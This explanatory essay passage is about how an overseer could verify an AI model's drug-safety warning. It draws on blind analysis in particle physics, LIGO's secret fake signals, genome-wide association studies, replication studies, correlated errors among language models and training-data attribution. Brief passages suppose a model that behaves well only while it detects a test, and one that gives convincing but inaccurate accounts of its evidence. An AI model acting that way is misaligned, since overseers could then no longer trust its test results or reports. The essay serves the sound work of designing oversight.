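In a 2015 search for particles that decay into two photons, the ATLAS team checked its prediction of the ordinary background by estimating it in two ways (*Search for resonances in diphoton events*, 2016). For masses between 720 and 780 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV), theory and simulation gave 6.7 photon pairs, and a smooth curve fitted to the real data gave 6.8. The team also fitted candidate curves to artificial data containing no new particle, and rejected any curve that produced too large a false signal.

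Physicists use blind analysis to avoid choosing methods that favour the answer they hope for. A separate team at CMS, the collider's other large general-purpose detector, searched for the same kind of particle. According to its *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016), the team used simulated events to settle its selection rules before looking at any real photon pairs above 500 GeV.

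When the result is a single number, a team can add a secret random amount to it. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) used an amount of up to 500 MeV in either direction, about 50 times the final uncertainty. An analyst who wanted the result to agree with theory could not tell which choices would bring it closer.

### An excess that vanished

ATLAS and CMS have different designs and study different collisions, so a fault in one should not appear in the other. In December 2015 both teams reported more photon pairs than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, which suggested a new particle. *Model-independent combination of diphoton constraints at 750 GeV* (2015) gives the strength of the excess as 3.6 standard deviations for ATLAS and 2.6 for CMS. The paper appeared the same month and already cited 46 attempts to explain the excess.

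Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, which chance alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. The warning about drug A, at 4.5 standard deviations, would also fall short of that standard.

In its full analysis, the ATLAS team calculated the significance of its excess as 3.9 standard deviations, or about one chance in 21,000. That is the chance that a random fluctuation would produce so large an excess at one particular mass and width, but the team had searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV. To correct for this, it simulated many experiments with no new particle, searched each in the same way, and recorded the most statistically significant false signal. After this correction, the significance of the excess fell to 2.1 standard deviations, or about one chance in 56. The CMS team, in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in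 proton-proton collisions* (2016), concluded that it needed more data.

By August 2016 both teams had nearly four times as much data. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a real excess of 3.9 standard deviations should have become about 7.6 in the new data alone. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reported no significant excess at that mass. When CMS combined its 2015 and 2016 data, its own excess fell from 2.9 standard deviations to 0.8.

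Two careful teams seem to have seen chance fluctuations in the same place. A second detector protects well against faulty equipment, but when physicists run many searches, two results will occasionally match by chance. The new data settled the question because the teams now knew where to look and no longer had to allow for a wide search. A hospital network could not get new data so quickly, because collecting four times as much data on the drug warning would mean waiting for another 160,000 carriers to take a drug that may harm them.

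### A disagreement nobody has explained

Theory and other measurements together predict that the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, has a mass of 80,353 ± 6 MeV. In 2022 the team behind CDF, a detector near Chicago whose collider had closed in 2011, reported the most precise measurement yet, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) puts this result 7.2 standard deviations from the prediction, a gap too large for chance to be a credible explanation.

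The CMS team then measured the W boson's mass as 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV from 117 million collisions, in agreement with the theory. It had first tested its method on the Z boson, whose mass physicists already know to within 2 MeV. A W boson can decay into a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) and a neutrino that escapes undetected, while a Z boson can decay into two muons. The team ignored one muon from each Z decay, so that it looked like a W decay, and recovered the correct Z mass.

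*The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) uses a May 2026 average for the W boson mass, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, that excludes CDF's measurement. The measurements in the average agree very well (p = 0.97). Including CDF's would reduce p to about 0.0006. If the other experiments are right, CDF's published value is wrong by more than seven times its stated uncertainty.

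The CDF team had also hidden its result from itself during the analysis. Blinding removes the temptation to steer towards a particular answer, but honest mistakes are still possible, although nobody has identified one here. *Status of the W boson mass* suggests that settling the question may require new measurements or a reanalysis of CDF's data by outsiders.

Experiments with separate detectors can still share errors, because they rely on the same theory. *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (2023) explains that physicists had to make the results comparable and estimate how correlated their uncertainties were before averaging them. When Fischer and colleagues averaged measurements of another quantity, the weak mixing angle, they assumed correlations of 25% to 75% between errors from models of the proton's interior. Treating every error as independent would have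 reduced the uncertainty of their average from 0.00021 to 0.00017.

### Planting a fake signal

The LIGO observatory uses detectors in Washington State and Louisiana to search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that slightly change the lengths of the detectors' four-kilometre arms. Nobody had detected one before 2015, so LIGO's scientists practised on fake signals, which they planted by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports thousands of these signals, nearly all planted at scheduled and catalogued times.

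A few of the planted signals were secret. According to LIGO, chosen members could plant "zero, one, or maybe more" signals and seal the details in an envelope until the searches were complete. Analysts therefore had to treat every candidate as possibly real and possibly fake.

On 16 September 2010 both detectors picked up what looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. To find out how often noise could imitate this, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time against the other's, so that any remaining match was an accident. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the signal was stronger than every such accident in its mass range. The estimated false alarm rate was one in 7,000 years. The scientists alerted telescopes, debated the much weaker evidence from the Virgo detector in Italy, and wrote a paper. Fairhurst, in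 *The Big Dog “GW event”!*, recounts that the managers revealed that the signal was fake shortly after the collaboration approved the paper. This was in March 2011, nearly six months after the signal.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which someone secretly planted a signal while the ground was shaking at the Louisiana site. A data-quality rule excluded that period, so the signal never reached the main list of candidates. The organisers then spoiled the rest of the test by revealing the details before the analysts had searched the excluded periods.

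Scientists who add fake signals to their data also need to keep good records of them. In 2026 a modern program searched LIGO's old data and found an unreported signal from June 2007. *GW070605* (2026) traces it, through the detector's auxiliary channels, to a fake signal that was injected secretly and that nobody had documented.

A blind injection tests analysts, their programs and their decisions. Recovering the fake signal injected in 2010 showed that the collaboration could recognise a wave of that kind, but it gave no evidence that any other signal was real.

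### Searching the genome

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands or millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for a link to a disease. Earlier researchers usually tested a few genes they had reason to suspect, and later studies did not confirm many of their findings. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues examined 18 well-known candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people, and found that as a group these genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

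Geneticists now share a significance threshold of 5 in 100 million, which is the usual 5% divided by roughly a million independent common variants. Because the whole field uses it, nobody has to trust a team's account of how many variants it tested. The drug warning's p-value of 3.4 in a million is almost 70 times the threshold, so it doesn't pass.

Researchers then take the few variants that pass and test them in a separate group of people, called a replication cohort. In a real case much like the drug warning, Ann Daly and colleagues in 2009 compared 51 patients who had liver injuries after taking the antibiotic flucloxacillin with 282 other people, using 866,399 genetic markers. One immune-system variant, HLA-B*57:01, was associated with the injury with a p-value below 10⁻³², and the association held in 23 new patients. As with M, few carriers are injured, only about one in 500 to 1,000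 of those who take the drug. The study could be small because it started from injured patients instead of waiting for injuries to appear in a database.

Teams often publish summary statistics, a file that lists each variant's estimated effect and its uncertainty but contains nobody's genome. Others can combine these files across studies. They can also look for confounding in them, using a method that Brendan Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues published in 2015. A variant that people inherit together with many neighbours is more likely to reflect a real effect from one of them, so real effects raise the association scores of such variants most. Differences in ancestry between patients and the comparison group tend to raise all scores by similar amounts.

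Checks can still miss tiny biases. Geneticists had added up the small effects of many variants on height and concluded that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller. In 2019, teams led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail found that most of the evidence disappeared when they used effect estimates from UK Biobank, a more uniform group of volunteers. Slight differences in ancestry had biased the earlier estimates. These biases were too small to discredit any one variant, but they accumulated when the effects were added up. Biases could accumulate in the same way in a learned statistic that reflects a very slight tendency across very many documents.

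### Sending the code to the records

Genetic summaries work because thousands of teams want the same table. For other questions, researchers can send their code to the data. OpenSAFELY, which Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford and its partners built in 2020, does this with the health records of most people in England:

1. A researcher writes an analysis and tests it on made-up records with the same structure as the real ones.
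2. The platform runs the code where the real records are already stored.
3. Trained checkers release the resulting tables once counts of seven or fewer are hidden and the others rounded.
4. The platform publishes the code and a log of every run.

The researcher never sees a patient's file. Another approved team can run the same code on the same records, which nobody could do with Surgisphere's data. An AI agent could work under these rules as well as a person could, and the public log would list its attempts, which the overseer needs to know to correct for a large search.

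But the overseer has to trust the platform to run the code honestly, because its tables come without a cryptographic proof. Hiding small counts also makes other checks harder. If 1,000 hospitals treated the 72 injured carriers, nearly every hospital's count would be too small to publish, so the overseer could not compare the breakdown with the hospitals' own figures.

### How often do published results hold up?

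Most research gets far less scrutiny than this. Reproduction means repeating an analysis on the same data, and replication means testing the same claim on new data. The largest recent measurements of both come from SCORE, a programme that examined social and behavioural research with the help of 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

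Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew 600 papers at random from 62 journals and could get the authors' data for only 24.3%. They tested 145 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the dataset from its original sources. The published numbers came out exactly for 52.6% of the papers, and at least approximately (generally within 15%) for 72.1%. Success depended heavily on what the checkers had to work with:

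| Available to the checkers | Papers | Exact | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original sources only | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

More recent papers have the same weak point. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Teams fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to repeat the cleaning, exclusions and construction of variables. An overseer therefore needs the log of changes to the data as well as a proof of the count.

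Language models make reproducing results much less work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran one on 4,452 sets of published data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Even a small mismatch in an appendix can count as a discrepancy, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions are wrong.

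Replication is a harder test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The new studies were large enough to have a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but they found a significant effect in the original direction for only 49.3% of papers. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

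If the effect behind the drug warning shrank in the same proportion, the 32 extra injuries would become about 13, and a second study of 40,000 carriers would reach significance only a little more than half the time. A single failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against the warning. SCORE's success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success, and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, finds that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion.

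### Testing a model the way LIGO tests its analysts

A hospital network could test a model by planting signals for it to find. The network would make many copies of its database and shuffle the injuries among the patients in each, which destroys every real link. In half of the copies, it would then pick a drug and a gene variant at random and add 32 injuries among the people who have both. The model would search every copy, with nothing to indicate which ones had a planted signal. If it found 60 out of 60 planted signals, the overseer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of signals like these. Any warning from a copy without a planted signal would be a false alarm.

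This kind of test suits AI better than people. LIGO's exercise occupied a large collaboration for six months, but a network can reset a model and repeat the test as often as its resources allow.

Convincing fakes can be hard to make. LIGO's fake wave moved the same mirrors a real wave would, but an invented liver injury needs matching blood tests, prescriptions and doctors' notes. A model that spotted an edited file could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

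Blind analysis transfers more easily. The network can replace the names of drugs with codes and hide which group took which drug until the model has fixed its method. Agents assigned an outlook, such as those in Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment, could not steer towards a conclusion if they didn't know which way each choice moved the result. A capable model might still identify a drug from the kinds of patients who take it. If it has already seen the real records, blinding fails for the same reason preregistration does.

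Both methods work only if someone can rerun the analysis. For a learned statistic, the equivalent of that analysis is training. A developer could plant an invented association in the corpus and check whether the model learns it, much as Treutlein and colleagues did with coin flips, but each test requires another training run.

### When the witnesses share a source

An overseer who has no analysis to rerun might ask several models the same question and count the answers. This can lead to overconfidence, which is why UK AISI lists "independence of evidence" among its open research problems. It points out that human judges have the same weakness because their biases are highly correlated. Adding more judges may therefore help less than expected.

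Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shared errors also affect the use of a trusted model as a judge. Judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

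Research on forecasting gives a rough estimate of how much a second opinion adds. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, by the formula for effective sample size. In a simulated market, ten such agents were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

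Using different companies' models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that figure above 1.3.

That calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they hadn't influenced each other or learned anything in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline. If some questions are harder, two unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. Kim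 and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing which wrong answers the models chose, although some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

The models in these studies are also old. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, so there is little reason to assume that newer ones are more independent.

An overseer could test both models on drugs and genes whose effects trials have already settled, then use the results to decide how much to discount their agreement about drug A. The average result could still be misleading, because two models that differ on most questions may have learned about M from the same few documents.

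A second hospital network in another country, with its own patients, diagnostic codes and analysts, would be much closer to the independent check that CMS provides for ATLAS. If 40,000 of its patients were carriers who had taken the drug and their true injury rate was 0.18%, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least the 52 injuries that a single planned test requires.

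## Can a model's belief be traced to its training data?

If no second hospital network is available, an overseer might look for the source of the warning in the model's training data. If the warning is a learned statistic, some documents pushed the weights towards it. Those documents might be clinical reports, forum rumours, or texts unrelated to M.

Researchers have built two kinds of tool for tracing a model's answer to documents in its training data. One searches the data for text that resembles the answer, and the other estimates how much each document changed the answer.

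### Searching the corpus

Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would be far too slow, so search tools prepare an index in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the seven-word text "drug A harms carriers drug A helps", the list looks like this:

| Starting position | Text from there on |
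|---|---|
| 2 | A harms carriers drug A helps |
| 6 | A helps |
| 4 | carriers drug A helps |
| 1 | drug A harms carriers drug A helps |
| 5 | drug A helps |
| 3 | harms carriers drug A helps |
| 7 | helps |

The two places where "drug A" occurs are now next to each other. A program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions give the count. This works for a phrase of any length, and doubling the corpus adds only one halving. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 42 halvings to search. The index uses seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

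The drug warning has no fixed wording, so an overseer would have to count passages that mention both M and drug A. *Counting Clues* (2025) does a similar count with infini-gram, measuring how often possible diagnoses appear near medical concepts in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. The two terms must be within 1,000 tokens of each other, a query can combine at most four alternative names, and capital letters affect the count. A drug with a generic name and several brand names would therefore take many queries.

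Even a complete count of passages would be a statistic about text, not patients. It would include passages reporting that carriers were unharmed, but it would miss most uneventful treatments because people seldom write about them. If 300 of 400 passages about carriers on drug A described a liver injury, the injury rate among carriers taking the drug could still be 0.10%.

OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer instead of a query. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. It searches all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens:

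1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those made of the least common words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The search took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a matching web page and judge whether to trust it.

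OLMoTrace looks for exact word matches, so it works poorly when a model rephrases what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name broke the match. A reworded medical warning would be hard to trace for the same reason.

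Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Suppose OLMoTrace finds a forum post with the words "carriers of M should avoid drug A". The model might have given the same warning without that post, because it was trained on 500 others or had generalised from a similar drug. The post's writer might also go on to call the advice a myth. A search that finds nothing is equally inconclusive. Treutlein and colleagues' models identified Paris from distances alone, so searching for its name in the documents that gave those distances would have found nothing.

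### How often does a fact have to appear?

The number of matching passages helps predict what a model knows, although a single match proves little. Researchers usually measure a fact's frequency by counting how often its two parts occur together. For "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) would count the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that such frequencies strongly predict which facts a model recalls, across languages and from early in training.

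Models tend to be better at recalling facts that appear often in their training data, but there are many exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with a billion weights through training. The model fit this pattern overall, but it also learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

A correlation with frequency doesn't show that the model relied on the passages counted. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested for this reliance by removing such passages from the training data. They trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and asked it about 3,221 facts whose two parts appeared together in at least ten sentences. It answered correctly for about 660 of them (20.5%). For each of those, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts. If either part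 was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it alone. Then they trained a new model on the remaining text.

Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The new model lost 261 of the 660 facts but still answered about 400 correctly. It also correctly answered about 160 that the first model had got wrong, partly because the deletions had made some wrong answers less likely. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model was more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital.

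Some of the 400 surviving facts may have had supporting sentences that the filter missed. A model can also guess an answer from related facts, or because the answer is common. So an overseer who found every passage linking M to drug A might still miss what the warning depends on.

### What if one document had counted for more?

Influence functions estimate a training document's causal effect on a model's output, meaning how the output would change if that document had counted slightly more or less in training. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

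Let θ stand for the model's weights and z₁ to z_N for its N training documents. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts document z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Now give one document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best weights shift slightly, to θ(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

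∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, a table showing how each slope of J changes when each weight changes. Solving for dθ/dε shows how the document moves the weights:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

The overseer cares about the model's output, not its weights. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the warning. By the chain rule,

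influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A positive influence means the document made the warning more likely. Deleting the document is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so it should change f by about −1/N times the influence.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts that value for each of five measurements, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Its loss is half the squared error, so the best θ is the average, 4. H is 1, and the gradient of the loss for the measurement 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on θ is 6. The formula predicts that deleting it will change θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the other four measurements average 2.5. If the 10 had been one of 100 measurements averaging 4, the predicted change would have been −0.060 and the true change −0.061.

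Large models need drastic approximations of H, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. A widely used method called EK-FAC ignores the interactions between a model's layers and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applies EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. It also leaves out the weights of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text.

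The method still needs a gradient for every document. Ranking the whole pretraining corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compressed the gradients and extended attribution to 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights. Its corpus is still only a thirtieth the size of the one OLMoTrace searches.

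The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, this assumption usually fails for neural networks, because developers rarely train them to convergence and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual fixes make the formula solvable, but the result no longer estimates the effect of deleting the document.

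### Checking the estimates by retraining

With so many approximations, influence scores need an independent test. The standard one, the linear datamodeling score, compares them with what happens when someone retrains the model:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of the documents each time.
2. Predict the model's output for each subset by adding up the scores of the documents in it.
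3. Train a new model on each subset, preferably several times with different random settings, and average the outputs.
4. Compare the ranking of the predicted outputs with the ranking of the real ones.

A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained GPT-2 on 400 subsets with 20 random settings each, for a total of 8,000 training runs. EK-FAC scored 0.464, even with scores averaged over ten models. Statistical corrections can reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of two to five, but the test is still limited to small models and short runs.

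*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduces a newer method that does much better. It fixes the order of the data and every other random choice, so that training always produces the same model. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a small change in each document's weight would have affected the output. This avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum.

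In a test on the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 when a random 1% of the fine-tuning data was removed, while older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as more data was removed, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the original training set.

MAGIC's main disadvantage is that answering each question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is acceptable for a short fine-tuning run, but not for tracing one warning through the pretraining of a large model.

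In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share this work across many predictions. They fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights on 2,048 short passages and traced 500 predictions. The score was 0.995 with a separate backward calculation for each prediction, 0.55 with 100 calculations shared across all 500, and 0.39 with 50.

Nobody can retrain a frontier model thousands of times, so *LoRIF* (2026) recommends a substitute called the tail-patch score. It measures how much likelier the answer becomes after the finished model is trained a little more on the highest-ranked documents. In the paper's experiments, methods that did well on the retraining test generally did well on this one too. But the score measures only the effect of the extra training, so a forum post that the model had never seen could score just as high as one that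 it had learned from.

### A few documents or many?

Attribution is most useful if a few documents explain the answer, because a person can read them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) offers some evidence that this happens. It scored more than 5 million text sequences for a model with 52 billion weights, and a small number of them accounted for a large part of the total influence.

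Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 questions that required simple mathematical reasoning. For the smaller model, the answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for each question. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which faced more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, it was 7% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one.

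The models seem to have learned reasoning methods, such as calculating the slope of a line, from documents that demonstrated them. The same documents tended to influence the answers to every question that used a given method, and each usually had less influence than a typical document had on the answer to a factual question. A belief about a broad pattern among carriers might also come from many documents that each contributed a little. But the researchers scored only a small sample of the corpus, so they may have missed more influential documents.

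Even for a plain fact, the most influential training text can be puzzling. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at facts that their model had demonstrably learned from the sentences they deleted. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments also named part of the fact.

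A fact is harder to trace to its training documents when many of them contain it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%.

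The researchers traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few words in a document carry the fact, and the scores of the other words outweigh theirs. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient for each word is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model is 99% sure of the word that matters, the multiplier is only 0.01. Yu and colleagues removed the multiplier and counted only each document's highest-scoring words, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

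The fix works because every document in the test taught the whole fact. But if the drug warning comes from a slight excess of injuries across thousands of case reports, no single report contains the excess, so there are no decisive words to find.

Suppose 10,000 documents each raised the logarithm of the warning's probability by 0.0002. Removing all of them would lower the probability from 74% to 10%, but removing any one would lower it only to 73.985%. The ten most influential documents would account for a thousandth of the total effect on the logarithm. If retraining with a different random setting typically changed the logarithm by 0.1, detecting the effect of one document would take at least 250,000 retrainings.

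A list of the most influential documents would also be one-sided. Reports of injured carriers make the model more likely to give the warning, and reports of unharmed carriers make it less likely to. An overseer who reads only the top of the ranking will see injuries whether the true rate is 0.18% or 0.10%, just as a prover can always produce 20 files of injured patients.

Adding up individual scores also ignores how documents jointly affect the model, a problem that both *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) discuss. If two case reports taught the model the same belief, deleting only one might change nothing, so each would seem unimportant even though deleting both would remove the belief.

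For a broad pattern, it makes more sense to test whole groups of documents. A developer could use corpus search to find every document that mentions both M and drug A, train a new model without them, and see whether it still gives the warning. In the example above, a drop from 74% to 10% would be obvious after one retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues did much the same with their facts, but doing so for a frontier model would mean repeating an enormously expensive training run.

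If the warning disappeared, the overseer would know that it depended on those documents, but the documents might still be forgeries or 200 rewrites of each of three case reports. If the warning remained, it might have come from something else, such as fine-tuning by doctors who reward caution. Ruis and colleagues scored only pretraining data, so their method would not detect the influence of fine-tuning.

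### Can the model report its own evidence?

It would be much easier to ask the model why it believes that M matters. Treutlein and colleagues' experiments give some reason for hope, since their models could state a learned statistic in words, such as that a coin was biased. But a model that can describe a regularity can't necessarily identify its source, because ordinary training changes the weights without recording which document caused which change. If a model answers that it learned the link from "several case series", it may just be predicting what a medical expert would say.

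Developers could try to build in such a record. Liu and colleagues mention work by Muhammad Khalifa and others, who trained models to cite documents from their pretraining data. An overseer with access to the corpus could check that a cited document exists and supports the claim. This would expose invented citations, but a real document that supports the claim might still have had no effect on the answer.

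Trainers may also reward explanations for sounding convincing when they cannot check where a belief came from. The model then has no more incentive to be honest about its sources than about the warning itself. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several attempts to train models to be more candid, including one that trains them to report hidden objectives. But a model could be open about its objectives and still be unable to identify the documents it learned about M from.

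Researchers could measure how accurately models report their evidence by controlling the training data. For example, they could fine-tune a model on 300 invented reports of injured carriers and 100 of unharmed ones, then ask it how many of each it had seen. Repeating this with different numbers would show whether the model's answers changed with them. Accurate answers would justify some trust in reports about similar material, though a model might do worse on scattered remarks from pretraining.

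### When the corpus is closed

Most of these methods require the training data, which the developers of most frontier models keep private. Arb Research, for example, describes the leading Chinese companies' models as "mostly open weights and closed data". With only the weights, an outsider can calculate ∇f, the gradient of the warning's probability, but not ∇L for the documents the model was trained on, which the influence formula also requires. Substituting a public corpus would show only which documents could have influenced the model if it had been trained on them. The summaries that disclosure laws require are far too general to replace the documents.

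An overseer may be able to recover some information about a closed corpus from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) reports that a model's internal representations of facts take a simpler, linear form when the facts were frequent in training. Merullo and colleagues used this to predict how often a model had seen a term, with low error even for a different model trained on other data. An overseer with the weights might be able to use this method to estimate whether M and drug A were common in the corpus, but not to learn what was written about them.

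If the overseer can't search the training data, the developer has to run the search and report the result, which makes the developer a prover too. For a simple count, the overseer could ask for a commitment to the corpus and a proof that the count is correct. An influence ranking is harder to check. The overseer could confirm that the developer ran EK-FAC correctly on the committed documents and still not know whether deleting the top-ranked ones would change the model's answer.

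## Can a readable summary stand in for the data?

An overseer who cannot trace the drug warning to particular documents could ask for a written account of what can be learned from the data, and then test that account. Christiano proposed a way to produce one in *Learning the prior* (2020). Barnes gave the method a second name, imitative generalisation, and worked through an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021).

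With unlimited time, a person could read every past record, draw lessons from them, and apply those lessons to new cases. Nobody can do this with billions of records, so in Christiano's scheme a computer searches for the lessons and people only judge them. The lessons form a text, Z. A good Z is plausible to people who haven't seen the data, and helps them predict each record. The system looks for the Z with the highest value of

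log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Each record has a question x, such as a patient's genes and prescriptions, and an answer y, such as whether the patient had a liver injury. Prior(Z) is the probability people give the text Z before seeing any records. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give the recorded answer if they took Z as true, and the sum covers every record. By Bayes' rule, the Z with the highest total is the one people would find most probable if they could read all the data and update on it correctly.

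The procedure goes as follows:

1. The system proposes a text Z.
2. People judge how plausible it is, or whether it is more plausible than another version.
3. Other people each take one record, assume that Z is true, and give a probability for each possible answer.
4. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. They score Z against all the records, and the search keeps the changes that raise the total.
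5. People use the final Z to answer a random sample of new questions. A model learns to imitate those answers and handles the remaining questions.

No person has to think about more than one record at a time. Training rewards the imitating models for matching what people would predict, whether or not the prediction is right, so storing facts about the data in these models doesn't increase their reward. Whatever the system learns from the data therefore has to go into Z.

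In the drug example, suppose Z gives everyone a 0.10% risk of liver injury, and the system considers adding a line that gives carriers of M who take drug A a risk of 0.18%. The new line makes the recorded answer 1.8 times as probable for the 72 injured carriers and slightly less probable for the other 39,928. The sum rises by about 10.3 (in natural logarithms), so the records are about 30,000 times as probable with the line as without it.

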